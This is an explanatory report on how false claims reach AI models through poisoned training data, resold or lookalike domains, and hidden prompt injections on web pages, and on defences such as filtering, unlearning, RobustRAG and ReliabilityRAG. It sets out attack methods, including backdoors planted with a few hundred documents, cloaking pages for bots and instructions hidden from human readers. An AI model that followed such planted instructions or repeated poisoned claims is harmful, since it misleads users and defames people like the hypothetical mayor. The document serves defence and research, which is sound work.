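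Filters may also do much worse when poisoned text looks ordinary. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples that read like normal questions and answers with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. Most filter settings caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best setting missed more than half. *TraceGuard* also had trouble with attackers who adapted to it, and it flagged examples in datasets that contained no poison.

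A developer who wants to protect particular people can get much better results by filtering only the pages that mention them. If the first filter works equally well on the 290 pages about Velling, it removes 225 of the 250 planted pages and most likely flags none of the 40 genuine ones. People can read all 290 in a few days. If they don't, the 25 planted pages the filter missed would make up nearly 40% of the remaining pages about her.

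### Small outlets and minority languages

A filter's error rate can be much higher for some sources than for the dataset as a whole. Suppose 100 million of the billion documents come from small outlets or are in minority languages, and the filter wrongly flags 6% of them but only 0.44% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 1%, but 6 million of the roughly 10 million clean documents removed come from a tenth of the dataset.

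One objection to source filters is that they exclude small outlets and minority languages. Developers often train quality filters to favour text that resembles Wikipedia or looks educational, and a parish newsletter or an article in dialect may score poorly on both. Language filters can have a larger effect. The filters in the HalfLife tests required a page to score above 0.65 for English and to contain at least two common English words, and only 40.4% of the pages that reached this stage passed. That rule makes sense for an English model, but in a multilingual model it would remove most Welsh journalism.

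Overfiltering can also help an attacker. If ten planted pages and 40 genuine ones mention Velling, 20% of the pages are planted. A filter that excluded small newspapers and removed 30 genuine *Courier* pages would raise that share to 50%.

Defenders of source filters can reply that small languages are more exposed to planted text. A developer could also set a separate threshold for each language, reduce a source's weight instead of excluding it, and ask speakers of the language to review flagged pages. Equal removal rates across languages wouldn't be enough, because a filter that handles Welsh badly could remove the right number of pages and still choose the wrong ones.

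The objection that filtering removes honest reporting from small outlets is convincing against filters that treat size or prestige as evidence of honesty. It is much weaker against filters that check whether a domain recently changed owners, which can leave a small paper's genuine archive in the dataset. Nobody seems to have measured how much reporting from small outlets these filters remove, so developers should publish removal rates by language and type of source.

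### Further training on clean text

If planted text has already affected a model, the simplest repair is to continue training the model on clean text. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps on models with their language-switching backdoor. The backdoor weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted text into training. In one case, the backdoor weakened faster at first than in another, but after 3,000 steps it was the stronger of the two. A developer who stops after an early improvement may therefore overestimate the repair.

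General clean text also contains little about Velling. Text that accurately reports the closed investigation would address the false claim directly, but the developer has to find out what happened and write or license that text. Training on it could also make the model mention the allegation to people who hadn't asked about it.

### Unlearning and editing

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular documents. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also restores what the model knew before training on those documents. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages with false versions of these facts, such as Nelson Mandela being born in the United States. They trained a model further on the passages, which corrupted its knowledge, and then applied several unlearning methods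 to it.

One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so that the planted text becomes less probable. It removed the false facts well but often failed to restore the true ones. A related method based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, did the same. A third method, which treats the planted passages as examples of bad answers, restored the original knowledge in most cases.

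Restoration worked best for facts that the model had been confident about before the corruption. It would therefore help Velling less, because a model that had learned almost nothing about her has few correct facts to restore. After unlearning, it might output "I don't know" or a different false story. Unlearning also worked better when the false facts were separated from unrelated text, so a developer should supply only the page's sentences about the bribe.

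All these methods need a list of the planted documents, but the developer may have only part of it. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a method for image models that works from an incomplete list. The average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. The experiments tested the removal of backdoors, so the result may not carry over to false claims in language models.

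Editing directly changes a chosen fact inside the model. Unlike unlearning, it requires knowing the correct fact, which is simple for a birthplace but much harder for an accusation that nobody has fully investigated. An edit can also change answers the developer didn't mean to change. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) reports that using editing to insert medical errors also affected related answers. After an edit about Velling, a developer should therefore check answers about the builder and the town's other contracts.

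### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Going back to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the planted text removes the text's effect completely, provided developers also remove the text from the data.

How much training must be repeated depends on when the model was first trained on the planted text. If 250 planted documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will appear, on average, about 0.4% of the way through the run (1/251). Going back that far means repeating nearly all of the training. A publisher that poisoned its model by fine-tuning it on 5,000 local articles has much less to repeat, because it can return to the original model and redo only the fine-tuning.

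Retraining is normally the most reliable form of unlearning, but Schoepf and Foster point out that it can fail after poisoning because planted documents left in the data can poison the model again. Removing only some of them might still be enough in some cases. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor but 100 were not, so removing 150 of the 250 before retraining would probably have prevented it.

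### Whether removed claims return

There is little direct evidence on whether a false claim about a person returns after a developer removes it from a model. Rezaei and colleagues compare a model before corruption, after corruption and after unlearning, but their framework does not include further training after that.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns planted material that had not been removed before further training. The medical models kept their errors through instruction training, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that planted behaviours survived clean post-training. These results don't show how often later training revives a claim that unlearning has suppressed.

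A claim can also return from outside the model. If the bribe report is still on the *Courier*'s domain at the next crawl, the developer may remove it from one model and then train the next one on a fresh copy. The developer should keep a list of the quarantined pages and their distinctive claims, apply it to each new crawl, and repeat the questions about Velling after every later round of training.

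## How resold domains and planted pages reach search-based answers

An assistant that searches the web can still find the bribe report after it has been removed from the model's training data. The stranger only needs a search engine to index the page (add it to the pages it can return) and rank it highly for a question about Velling. This requires no model training, so answers can change within a day.

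The stranger also needs far less text to influence a search-based answer than to poison a training dataset. Planted pages in a dataset are mixed in with every genuine page about Velling, but an assistant may read only a handful of pages before it answers. If it reads five and one is the *Courier*'s report, the report is a fifth of its material, however many accurate pages rank lower. If two of the others are blogs that copied the report, three of the five pages contain the accusation.

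The wording of a question affects which pages the search returns, as when someone adds "bribe" to a search for Velling's name. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites a Google figure that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. Unusual searches like these are the most likely to turn up few reliable pages.

### How a lapsed domain keeps its ranking

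A search engine answers from a stored index of the web, so its results can be out of date. Suppose the *Courier*'s domain lapses and the search engine takes four months to drop the newspaper's articles. If the stranger buys the domain during that time, an assistant that follows one of the old listings gets whatever the stranger puts at that address. This resembles split-view poisoning, because the search engine ranked one page and the assistant reads another. The attack works only if the listing outlasts the waiting period before anyone can buy the expired name.

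When the search engine does revisit the site, it finds the new content, but other websites still link to the domain. The domain's history may also help pages that didn't exist before the sale. Google states in its current spam policies that it generally presumes pages, including new ones, to match the overall quality of the other pages on a domain. A bribe report on the *Courier*'s domain might therefore start with some of the standing the newspaper's journalism earned.

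Outsiders can't measure how much standing in search a domain has kept. Google's ranking systems mainly assess individual pages but also use some site-wide signals. Several companies sell "authority" scores for websites, but Google says it doesn't produce these scores or use any signal that corresponds to them.

New pages can inherit a site's search ranking even when its domain has not expired. Portal and Burton, of Infoblox, describe a February 2025 case in which a group they call Hazy Hawk took over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by finding gaps in its DNS records. Hundreds of new addresses on one subdomain suddenly appeared in search results, ranked higher because of the agency's credibility. These addresses led visitors to scams and malware.

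### The Web Hole study

In a study called Web Hole, AIR Security, which sells security products, searched for lapsed domains that an assistant might still visit. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain has died, but the search engine remembers it"), reports that AIR ran about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants, examined about 6,500 sites, and found 36 unregistered domains that still appeared in the results.

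The 36 unregistered domains made up about 0.55% of the sites. None could have affected an answer at the time, because an unregistered domain returns no page. AIR described only what a buyer could do with such domains, and presented no evidence that attackers had used them on a large scale.

Like Carlini and colleagues' measurements of training datasets, the count leaves out lapsed domains that someone had already bought. The results also don't apply directly to questions about politicians. The two examples AIR named came up for programming questions, which often lead to small help sites that their owners later abandon. The rate of lapsed domains may be higher or lower for local news.

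AIR focused mainly on prompt injection. In its scenario, Anthropic's Claude runs a search, receives a list of results with short descriptions, and downloads a page if it needs more. A language model summarises the page before passing the summary to Claude. Instructions on the page could get through this process disguised as reference material. An ordinary false claim may get through more easily, as in the HalfLife rewriting tests, because a summary is supposed to keep a page's main claims.

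The study also found sites that show one version of a page to bots and another to people. A defender who opens the *Courier*'s article in a browser might therefore see a harmless story while an assistant gets the bribe report. To check what an assistant read, the defender needs the text the assistant downloaded.

AIR has a commercial interest in publicizing the problem, and it has demonstrated similar weaknesses elsewhere. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR published a harmless-looking add-on for AI agents, waited until security scanners had approved it, and then changed a web page that the add-on told agents to read. AIR says the add-on reached about 26,000 agents. As with a resold domain, the page's contents changed after it had passed a check.

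### Assistants that cited resold and hacked sites

The clearest examples of assistants using such sites come from online gambling. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes several sites that the researcher Brockbank found among ChatGPT's sources. One domain had belonged to a defunct arts charity, and the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had all linked to it. Its new owner used it to promote gambling, and ChatGPT cited it when asked about casinos that require no deposit.

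Another site, once connected with a United Nations youth coalition, now promoted casinos outside GamStop, a British scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling sites. The only external link in its list of recommendations led to another repurposed domain. A different site still had its original owner, but a hacker had added a page recommending British casinos.

These cases show that ChatGPT has cited resold domains in real answers, but not why it chose them. Old links from major news organisations to the charity's site are a likely reason, but the pages may also have matched the questions unusually well, since few reputable sites publish lists of no-deposit casinos. The motive was money, and none of the examples includes claims about politicians.

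An ownership check would not catch the hacked site. A defender would have to notice that one page didn't fit with the rest.

### Google's rule on expired domains

Google made "expired domain abuse" a named violation in March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines it as buying an expired domain and using it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content of little or no value to users. An example is casino material on a former medical site. The rule permits using an old domain for a new, original site meant to serve people.

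Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. An offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. If a reviewer imposes the penalty, the site's owner receives a notice and can ask Google to reconsider.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2024 spam updates* (2024) reports that Google began targeting expired domain abuse the same week it released the new rules, through an accompanying update. Google added the violation to its public reporting form in late May, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). A resident of Eastmere who recognised the false *Courier* could report it there, but Google says it uses these reports to improve its detection systems, so one report may not lead to action against the site.

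For two years, Google's spam policies didn't explicitly mention AI-written answers. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that the policies also cover AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search). According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the clarification added no new rules, and enforcement can lag far behind an announcement. Google introduced Penguin, its system against manipulative links, in 2012, but did not fully deploy a later system, SpamBrain, against such links until December 2022.

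The rule fits a casino on a charity's domain better than the false *Courier*, because a site that publishes readable local news has some value to users and its owner can claim to be reviving the paper. If the site copies articles from other outlets, as the false *Ashland Daily Tidings* apparently did, it may break Google's separate rule on scraping. Google's definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate its AI answers, which would cover the false *Courier* if Google could prove the stranger's purpose. But none of these rules requires Google to check whether Velling took a bribe, and they don't apply to assistants that use another company's search engine.

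### One invented article

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could change what assistants said about him. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes how he posted an article on his personal website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The article cited a South Dakota championship that never took place, and it listed both invented rivals and real journalists who had agreed to appear.

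The article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

The test shows that one page can be enough when nothing else covers a subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic, so Germain had no competition. The result can't be applied to a head of government, because the same search would return hundreds of other pages.

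Germain's result may not carry over fully to Velling either. His claim was harmless and flattered him, while developers often train models to be careful with accusations of crime. His site also belonged to a working journalist, which may have helped it. But the stranger has the *Courier*'s name and old links, which Germain lacked. Claude's different result came from only one test, so it could reflect the pages its search returned as much as better judgement.

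Companies had already used the same method for profit. PPC Land reports that by May 2025, businesses were publishing articles ranking their own companies best in their field, and AI Overviews cited these articles as authoritative. Scammers have also got false company phone numbers into AI Overviews, according to BGR.

BGR also describes a December 2025 study in which Ahrefs, a marketing firm, asked ChatGPT for recommendations. ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time, and the researcher rated a third of these as coming from "low authority domains". Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 posts it cited had been updated that year. BGR concludes that recency mattered most, but the 80% figure doesn't prove this unless we also know how many of the posts ChatGPT didn't cite were equally recent. If ChatGPT does favour new pages, the stranger's pages have an advantage over the *Courier*'s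 old, accurate articles about the building contract.

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that AI Overviews were "99% spam-free". Even if that is accurate for searches overall, spam could still dominate the answers to rare ones. For example, if 50 of every 10,000 searches concerned subjects with almost no reliable coverage, and spammers controlled the answers to all 50, 99.5% of answers would still be spam-free as long as the rest were clean.

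### Lookalike sites and invented addresses

A false site can also use a domain that never belonged to the organisation it imitates. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026. The clothing company Next absorbed it, and the official Russell & Bromley website disappeared. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, relays a *Guardian* report that when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the retailer's site that were designed to steal money and bank details.

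The swindlers used new addresses that sounded official. They didn't need the retailer's old domain, because customers were still searching for the brand and it no longer had its own site. Anna Jones of Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, suggested that someone might have poisoned ChatGPT's training data. Nothing in the report confirms this, and live search is a simpler explanation, since the fake sites copied a shop that had closed only months earlier.

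The same thing could happen in Eastmere. If a former *Courier* reporter bought back the paper's domain to keep it safe, the stranger could still register a similar name with a different ending and publish the bribe report there. Someone who checked only the original domain would find an honest owner and miss the copy.

In other cases the model makes up the address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, 37% of which did not resolve to a working site. Anyone who registers a domain that a model often invents will receive the people and software agents the model sends there. Unit 42 calls this "phantom squatting".

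Unit 42 counted about 250,000 invented domains that were open to registration, but that total is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown. Only about 87,600 addresses had a main domain that nobody had registered, and the rest combined an existing domain with an invented page or subdomain. Unit 42 also wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses in models, so the 37% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users receive a dead address. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against the problem.

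Some attackers have already registered such names. Kumari's *What is AI squatting?* describes a marketplace address that models repeatedly invented for a national postal operator. Attackers registered it 23 days after Unit 42's system flagged it, and used a copy of the postal service's website to collect card details and identity documents. They may not have got the idea from a model, since a person could plausibly have thought of the name.

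Plainly worded questions can also produce wrong addresses. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 131 hostnames the model gave, 34% did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

Website owners can make the same mistake in material they write for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a search of 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. On 120 of them, or about 1.9%, instructions for agents pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and received the first contact from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour.

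The four kinds of site differ in how an assistant gets to them and in what a check of the domain would find.

| Kind of site | How the assistant reaches it | Existing links and ranking | What the domain's history shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resold domain | Old links and search listings | Inherited from the previous owner | A change of owner, though sometimes hard to see |
| Hacked site | The site's normal ranking | Those of the real owner | No change |
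| Lookalike site | A name close to the one the user asked for | None at first | Usually a recent first registration |
| Invented domain | An address the model generates | None | No registration until someone buys it |

A filter that flags newly registered domains would catch many lookalike sites and invented domains. It would be less reliable for resold domains, because some keep their original registration date, and it would miss hacked sites.

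### Being retrieved, then steering the answer

Researchers have studied planted text more systematically in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages in a database and gives them to a model with the question. The standard early attack is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou, Geng and colleagues. For it to succeed, the system must retrieve the planted text for the attacker's chosen question, and the text must then lead the model to the intended answer.

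The attack produced the chosen answer about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question in databases of millions of texts. The database's size offered little protection because the system passed only the closest matches to the model, five by default, and the planted texts could fill all five places.

An attacker on the open web has a harder task than in the experiments, where the planted texts were already in the database and the system chose passages by how closely they matched the question. A web search engine also considers links, site quality and signs of spam. A resold domain mainly helps with the first condition, by giving the planted page a better chance of ranking. It may also help with the second, if the model gives more weight to a page that appears to come from a newspaper.

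The estimated risk for a particular question is the chance that the assistant retrieves the page multiplied by the chance that its answer repeats the claim after reading it. The figures here are invented.

| Question | Page retrieved | Claim repeated if retrieved | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor of Eastmere? | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| What should I know about Nora Velling? | 30% | 40% | 12% |
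| Did Nora Velling take a bribe? | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Someone who tested only the first question would conclude that the bribe report had almost no effect. By the same calculation, a defender reduces the overall risk as much by halving the chance of retrieval as by halving the chance that the model repeats what it reads.

Later research has tested commercial search products, which include ranking and spam filters. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, observed AI search engines quoting malicious content and citing malicious websites. They report that a defence they built reduced the risk but also cut the available information by about 10.7%.

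Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which search engines that use language models filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate rankings. At that rate, 220 of every 100,000 attempts would still get through. The figure is for older methods, which a fluent news article on a domain with a long history may not resemble. This could explain ChatGPT's casino citations despite the high filtering rate.

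### Hidden instructions on web pages

A page can also meet the second condition through prompt injection, by including instructions for the model to favour its version. Google and the security company Forcepoint looked for such instructions on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google used a crawl of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, which included blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media.

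Some of the instructions were harmless, such as a request to write like a bird. Others were meant to manipulate search results, steal data or delete files. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but we can't tell from a percentage increase how common such cases are.

Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Many of the pages hid their instructions from human readers by making the text tiny or nearly transparent, or by putting it in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display.

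Help Net Security also quotes Forcepoint's view that an assistant that can only summarise pages is low-risk compared with one that can send emails or make payments. That ranking makes sense for theft and sabotage, but it understates the risk to Velling, because a summary that repeats the bribe report harms her even if the assistant can't do anything else.

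## Protecting answers drawn from live search

An assistant can stop the bribe report when it chooses which pages to fetch, when it reads them, or when it writes the answer. No single check is reliable, but a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

### Choosing which pages to fetch

An exclusion list names sites that an assistant should never fetch. A source rating is less drastic because it gives each site a score, and the assistant can rank low-scoring sites lower or demand more support for their claims. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) says that filters can "completely" rid models of planted disinformation, but it is a press release from a company that sells ratings.

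A source's rating, like its weight in training, should apply only while the same owner holds the domain. Tracing a domain's history takes too long for a system that must answer in seconds, so the developer should collect registration dates and suspected ownership changes in advance and update them every few weeks.

A new domain or a new owner doesn't prove bad intent, so the assistant could read these sites but not repeat an accusation that appears nowhere else. For example, it could still use the false *Courier* for the opening hours of Eastmere's town hall.

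### A continually updated exclusion list

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that tries to make disinformation unprofitable, found two assistants repeating false or contested claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) proposes a continually updated exclusion list of sites linked to known hostile states.

It tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and one of 34 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, so there is no evidence that the list made answers more accurate, though the sample was too small to show a difference. One possible reason for the similar counts is that excluding a page moves the next one up, and when few pages cover a topic, the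 next page may carry the same claim.

One objection is about who decides what goes on the list, since the people who compile such lists are themselves the subject of political disputes. In July 2026, the Global Disinformation Index welcomed a US federal court's decision to suspend an immigration policy that the government had used to bar the Index's chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country. A developer can make a list easier to challenge by publishing the evidence for each entry and hearing appeals, though the operators can then see which domains to abandon.

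Lists also lag behind new domains. The Romanian newspaper Libertatea's *Mistral, compania emblematică de inteligență artificială din Europa, răspândește propagandă rusească* ("Mistral, Europe's flagship AI company, spreads Russian propaganda") reports that a single pro-Russian network had 286 active sites in April 2026. Even if all 191 entries on the Index's list had belonged to that network, the list would have missed 95 of the sites.

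The number of unlisted sites at any time is roughly the number that open each week multiplied by the weeks it takes to list them. If a network opens ten sites a week and the list's keepers take three weeks to add each one, about 30 are unlisted at any time. Cutting the delay to one week reduces that to about ten.

Blocking known sites is also difficult. GlobeNewswire's *The consequences are extremely serious* (2026) describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in six European Union countries, where internet providers blocked fewer than a quarter of attempts to reach Russian outlets sanctioned by the EU. A developer has more control over which sites its assistant uses than a government has over dozens of internet providers, but in both cases the operator of a blocked site can easily republish the same text elsewhere.

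An assistant may have good reason to cite a hostile source, such as when someone asks what Russian state media claim about a battle. The Index says such citations are not a problem if the answer names the source clearly and puts the claim in context. A developer could therefore exclude only sites that impersonate others, and label other hostile sources.

None of this would help Velling much. The stranger in Eastmere doesn't work for a foreign state, and a national list would probably never include a small-town newspaper.

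### Keeping page text separate from instructions

An assistant's software should treat the text of a fetched page as material to assess, and should never follow instructions in it. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint says every page an AI agent reads is a potential attack unless a strict boundary separates data from instructions.

The software can start by deleting text that a browser wouldn't show to a human reader. This removes many hidden instructions, but also some harmless text, such as labels that screen readers read aloud to blind users. The software can then mark where each page begins and ends, and the developer can train the model to ignore commands between the marks. The model still receives instructions and page text in the same input, so this protection depends on training and can fail.

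In a stricter design, one model reads the page and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as the publisher, the date and the claim about Velling. A second model sees only the form and writes the answer, which leaves little room for instructions hidden in the page. The false claim still reaches the second model, as it does with summaries.

### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that works against both hidden instructions and false claims. An ordinary assistant puts all the pages into one prompt, so a single bad page can affect how the model uses the others. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each page separately, then combines the answers. A hidden instruction to ignore Velling's denials can affect only the answer from its own page, because the model reads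 that page without the others.

When there are only a few possible answers, combining them is a simple vote. The model outputs "I don't know" if a page doesn't address the question, and those pages don't count. The defence can then guarantee the result under a condition that is easy to check:

v₁ − v₂ > k

Here k is the number of bad pages, and v₁ and v₂ are the votes from the real pages for the leading answer and the runner-up. Each bad page can add only one vote to the runner-up, so if v₁ − v₂ is larger than k, the bad pages can't change the winner, whatever they contain.

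Suppose a resident asks whether Velling took a bribe, and the search returns ten real pages. Six report that prosecutors closed their investigation without finding anything, so each counts as a "no". The other four are about road repairs and similar matters. The stranger then gets some pages into the top ten, and each replaces the lowest-ranked real page still there.

| Planted pages | Real pages: "no" | Real pages: "I don't know" | Planted pages: "yes" | Result |
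|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Tie |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

The guarantee holds for up to three planted pages, because the real pages' lead of four is still greater than three. Four planted pages produce a tie even though they are a minority of the ten, because two of the real pages are not counted in the vote. With five, the false claim wins. If only two real pages had covered the investigation, which may be more realistic for a small-town mayor, two planted pages would have been enough for a tie.

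### Combining longer answers

Many questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, and two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG handles this by extracting keywords from each answer and counting how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold,

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of pages that gave an answer and α and β are settings. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the pages again.

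For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. In the example with two planted pages, seven pages give an answer, so the threshold is 1.4 and a word that appears in both planted answers is kept. For biographies, they set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which would raise the threshold in this example to 2.8 and remove the word. A high threshold also removes true details that only one or two pages mention, such as the date prosecutors closed the file.

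Keywords work well for questions whose answer is a name or a place. They probably work less well for accusations, because "took a bribe" and "did not take a bribe" share most of their words.

Another version combines the pages while the model is writing. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every next token from each page separately. The software then adds up each token's probabilities across the pages, so a page can contribute at most 1 to any token's total. If no token has a clear lead, the software can use the one the model would have chosen without any pages.

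Xiang and colleagues tested both versions with ten Google results per question, one of them malicious. Attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against an undefended system succeeded about 10% of the time with the defense. On 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, the defended system answered 71 correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69 for the undefended system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious page contained.

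The defence reduced quality more for longer texts. When one model wrote short biographies, its quality score fell even without an attack, from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with the keyword method and 71.2 with the token method. Questions about politicians often call for this kind of answer. The defence also made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower, and its guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten pages were bad.

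### When pages copy one another

Voting counts each page as new evidence. Suppose the stranger has two pages in the top ten, but three bloggers have copied the bribe report in good faith. The false "yes" then wins by 5 to 3, just as if the stranger had written all five pages.

The remedy is to give each original source one vote, however many pages repeat it. The five pages then count as one, and the claim loses by 3 to 1. But if the three remaining "no" pages all reprint one news agency's report, they also count as one, and the result is a tie. Counting origins can weaken a true account, as deduplicating training data can, so the assistant needs a sensible way to handle ties.

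Models don't reliably discount copies by themselves. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested claims about invented people, so no model could know the answers from training. Two models that the researchers ran locally accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, even when they were told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, did take such notes into account. However, the researchers supplied the information about origins, so the result doesn't show that Gemini could identify copied pages on its own.

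Telling a model where pages come from can also reduce the weight it gives to separate documents. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier work that found reductions of 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is at most 3 percentage points for a claim that a model rates as 50% likely. It may be safer for software to group the copies before the model sees them, using near-duplicate detection, shared ownership and links back to an original article, though some reworded copies would still be missed.

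### Newer versions and their costs

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by having a model answer from each page separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. The assistant writes its answer from the full text of the chosen pages, so it loses less detail than it would with keywords.

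The table shows their results with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, one of which contained a prompt injection. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, top page attacked | RealtimeQA, tenth page attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
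| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 79 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by about one point, while RobustRAG lowered them by 6 points on RealtimeQA and 20 on biographies. On two smaller models, ReliabilityRAG raised RealtimeQA accuracy from 64% to 70% without an attack, perhaps because it discards irrelevant pages.

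Its main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are bad and that the checking model rarely misses a contradiction. That model scored about 91% on standard tests but only 70.2% on deliberately difficult ones. The claim that prosecutors investigated Velling doesn't contradict the claim that they found nothing, so the model wouldn't flag a page that misleads by leaving out the second. The tie-breaking rule is also a risk when a resold domain has kept its ranking. In the example with four votes on each side, the bribe report would win if the *Courier* ranked first.

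*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of pages instead of single ones. It converts each combination into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the combinations. This works only if most combinations contain no planted page. Ten pages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two pages are planted but only 21 if three are, so with pairs the method could tolerate two planted pages in ten. On one dataset with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, 71% of answers were correct and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

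Other defences rely more on the model's own judgement. AstuteRAG compares the pages with what the model already knows, and InstructRAG, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes it, has the model explain how each page supports the answer. In one test by Shen and colleagues, on a model with 3 billion parameters, an attack on the top page reduced accuracy on RealtimeQA from 66% to 3% for AstuteRAG and to 7% for InstructRAG. Tan and colleagues point out that methods based on the model's knowledge are limited when it knows little about the subject, which would be the case for Velling.

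Even strong models need these defences. *RAGStress* (2026) gave five models clean and corrupted pages. With clean pages, all five answered at least 98.6% of questions correctly, but corruption reduced their accuracy by 10 to 71 percentage points. A developer who compares models only on clean pages will miss these differences. Moderate contradictions sometimes did more harm than obvious ones.

### Naming sources and declining to answer

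If the vote is close or only one source exists, the assistant can attribute the claim to whoever made it. Claude did this in one answer that the Global Disinformation Index collected. When asked whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and that it had found no independent confirmation.

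*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek present Russian state media in their answers. A label such as "state-controlled" helps readers who don't recognise an outlet's name. The label should depend on who controls the editors, because many public broadcasters receive state money but choose their own stories. It also has to apply to copies of an article, or an operator can remove it by republishing the article on an unknown site.

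Attribution is useful only if the cited page supports the answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven search systems on the same search results and found that they often answered from the short extracts in the results list without opening a page. Citations misrepresented their source 6.4% of the time when the system had read only extracts, compared with 2.3% when it had opened the page it cited. Harder questions might explain part of that gap, but requiring an assistant to open a page before citing it to support an accusation is a simple precaution.

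Voting among sources doesn't help when there is only one, as in the hot-dog test from the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), where the only source was Germain's own page. An assistant could require two independent sources or an official record before repeating an accusation of crime. It would then leave the bribery accusation out of its answer to a general question about Velling. If someone asked about the bribe directly, it would explain that it found one unconfirmed report on a site that recently changed owners.

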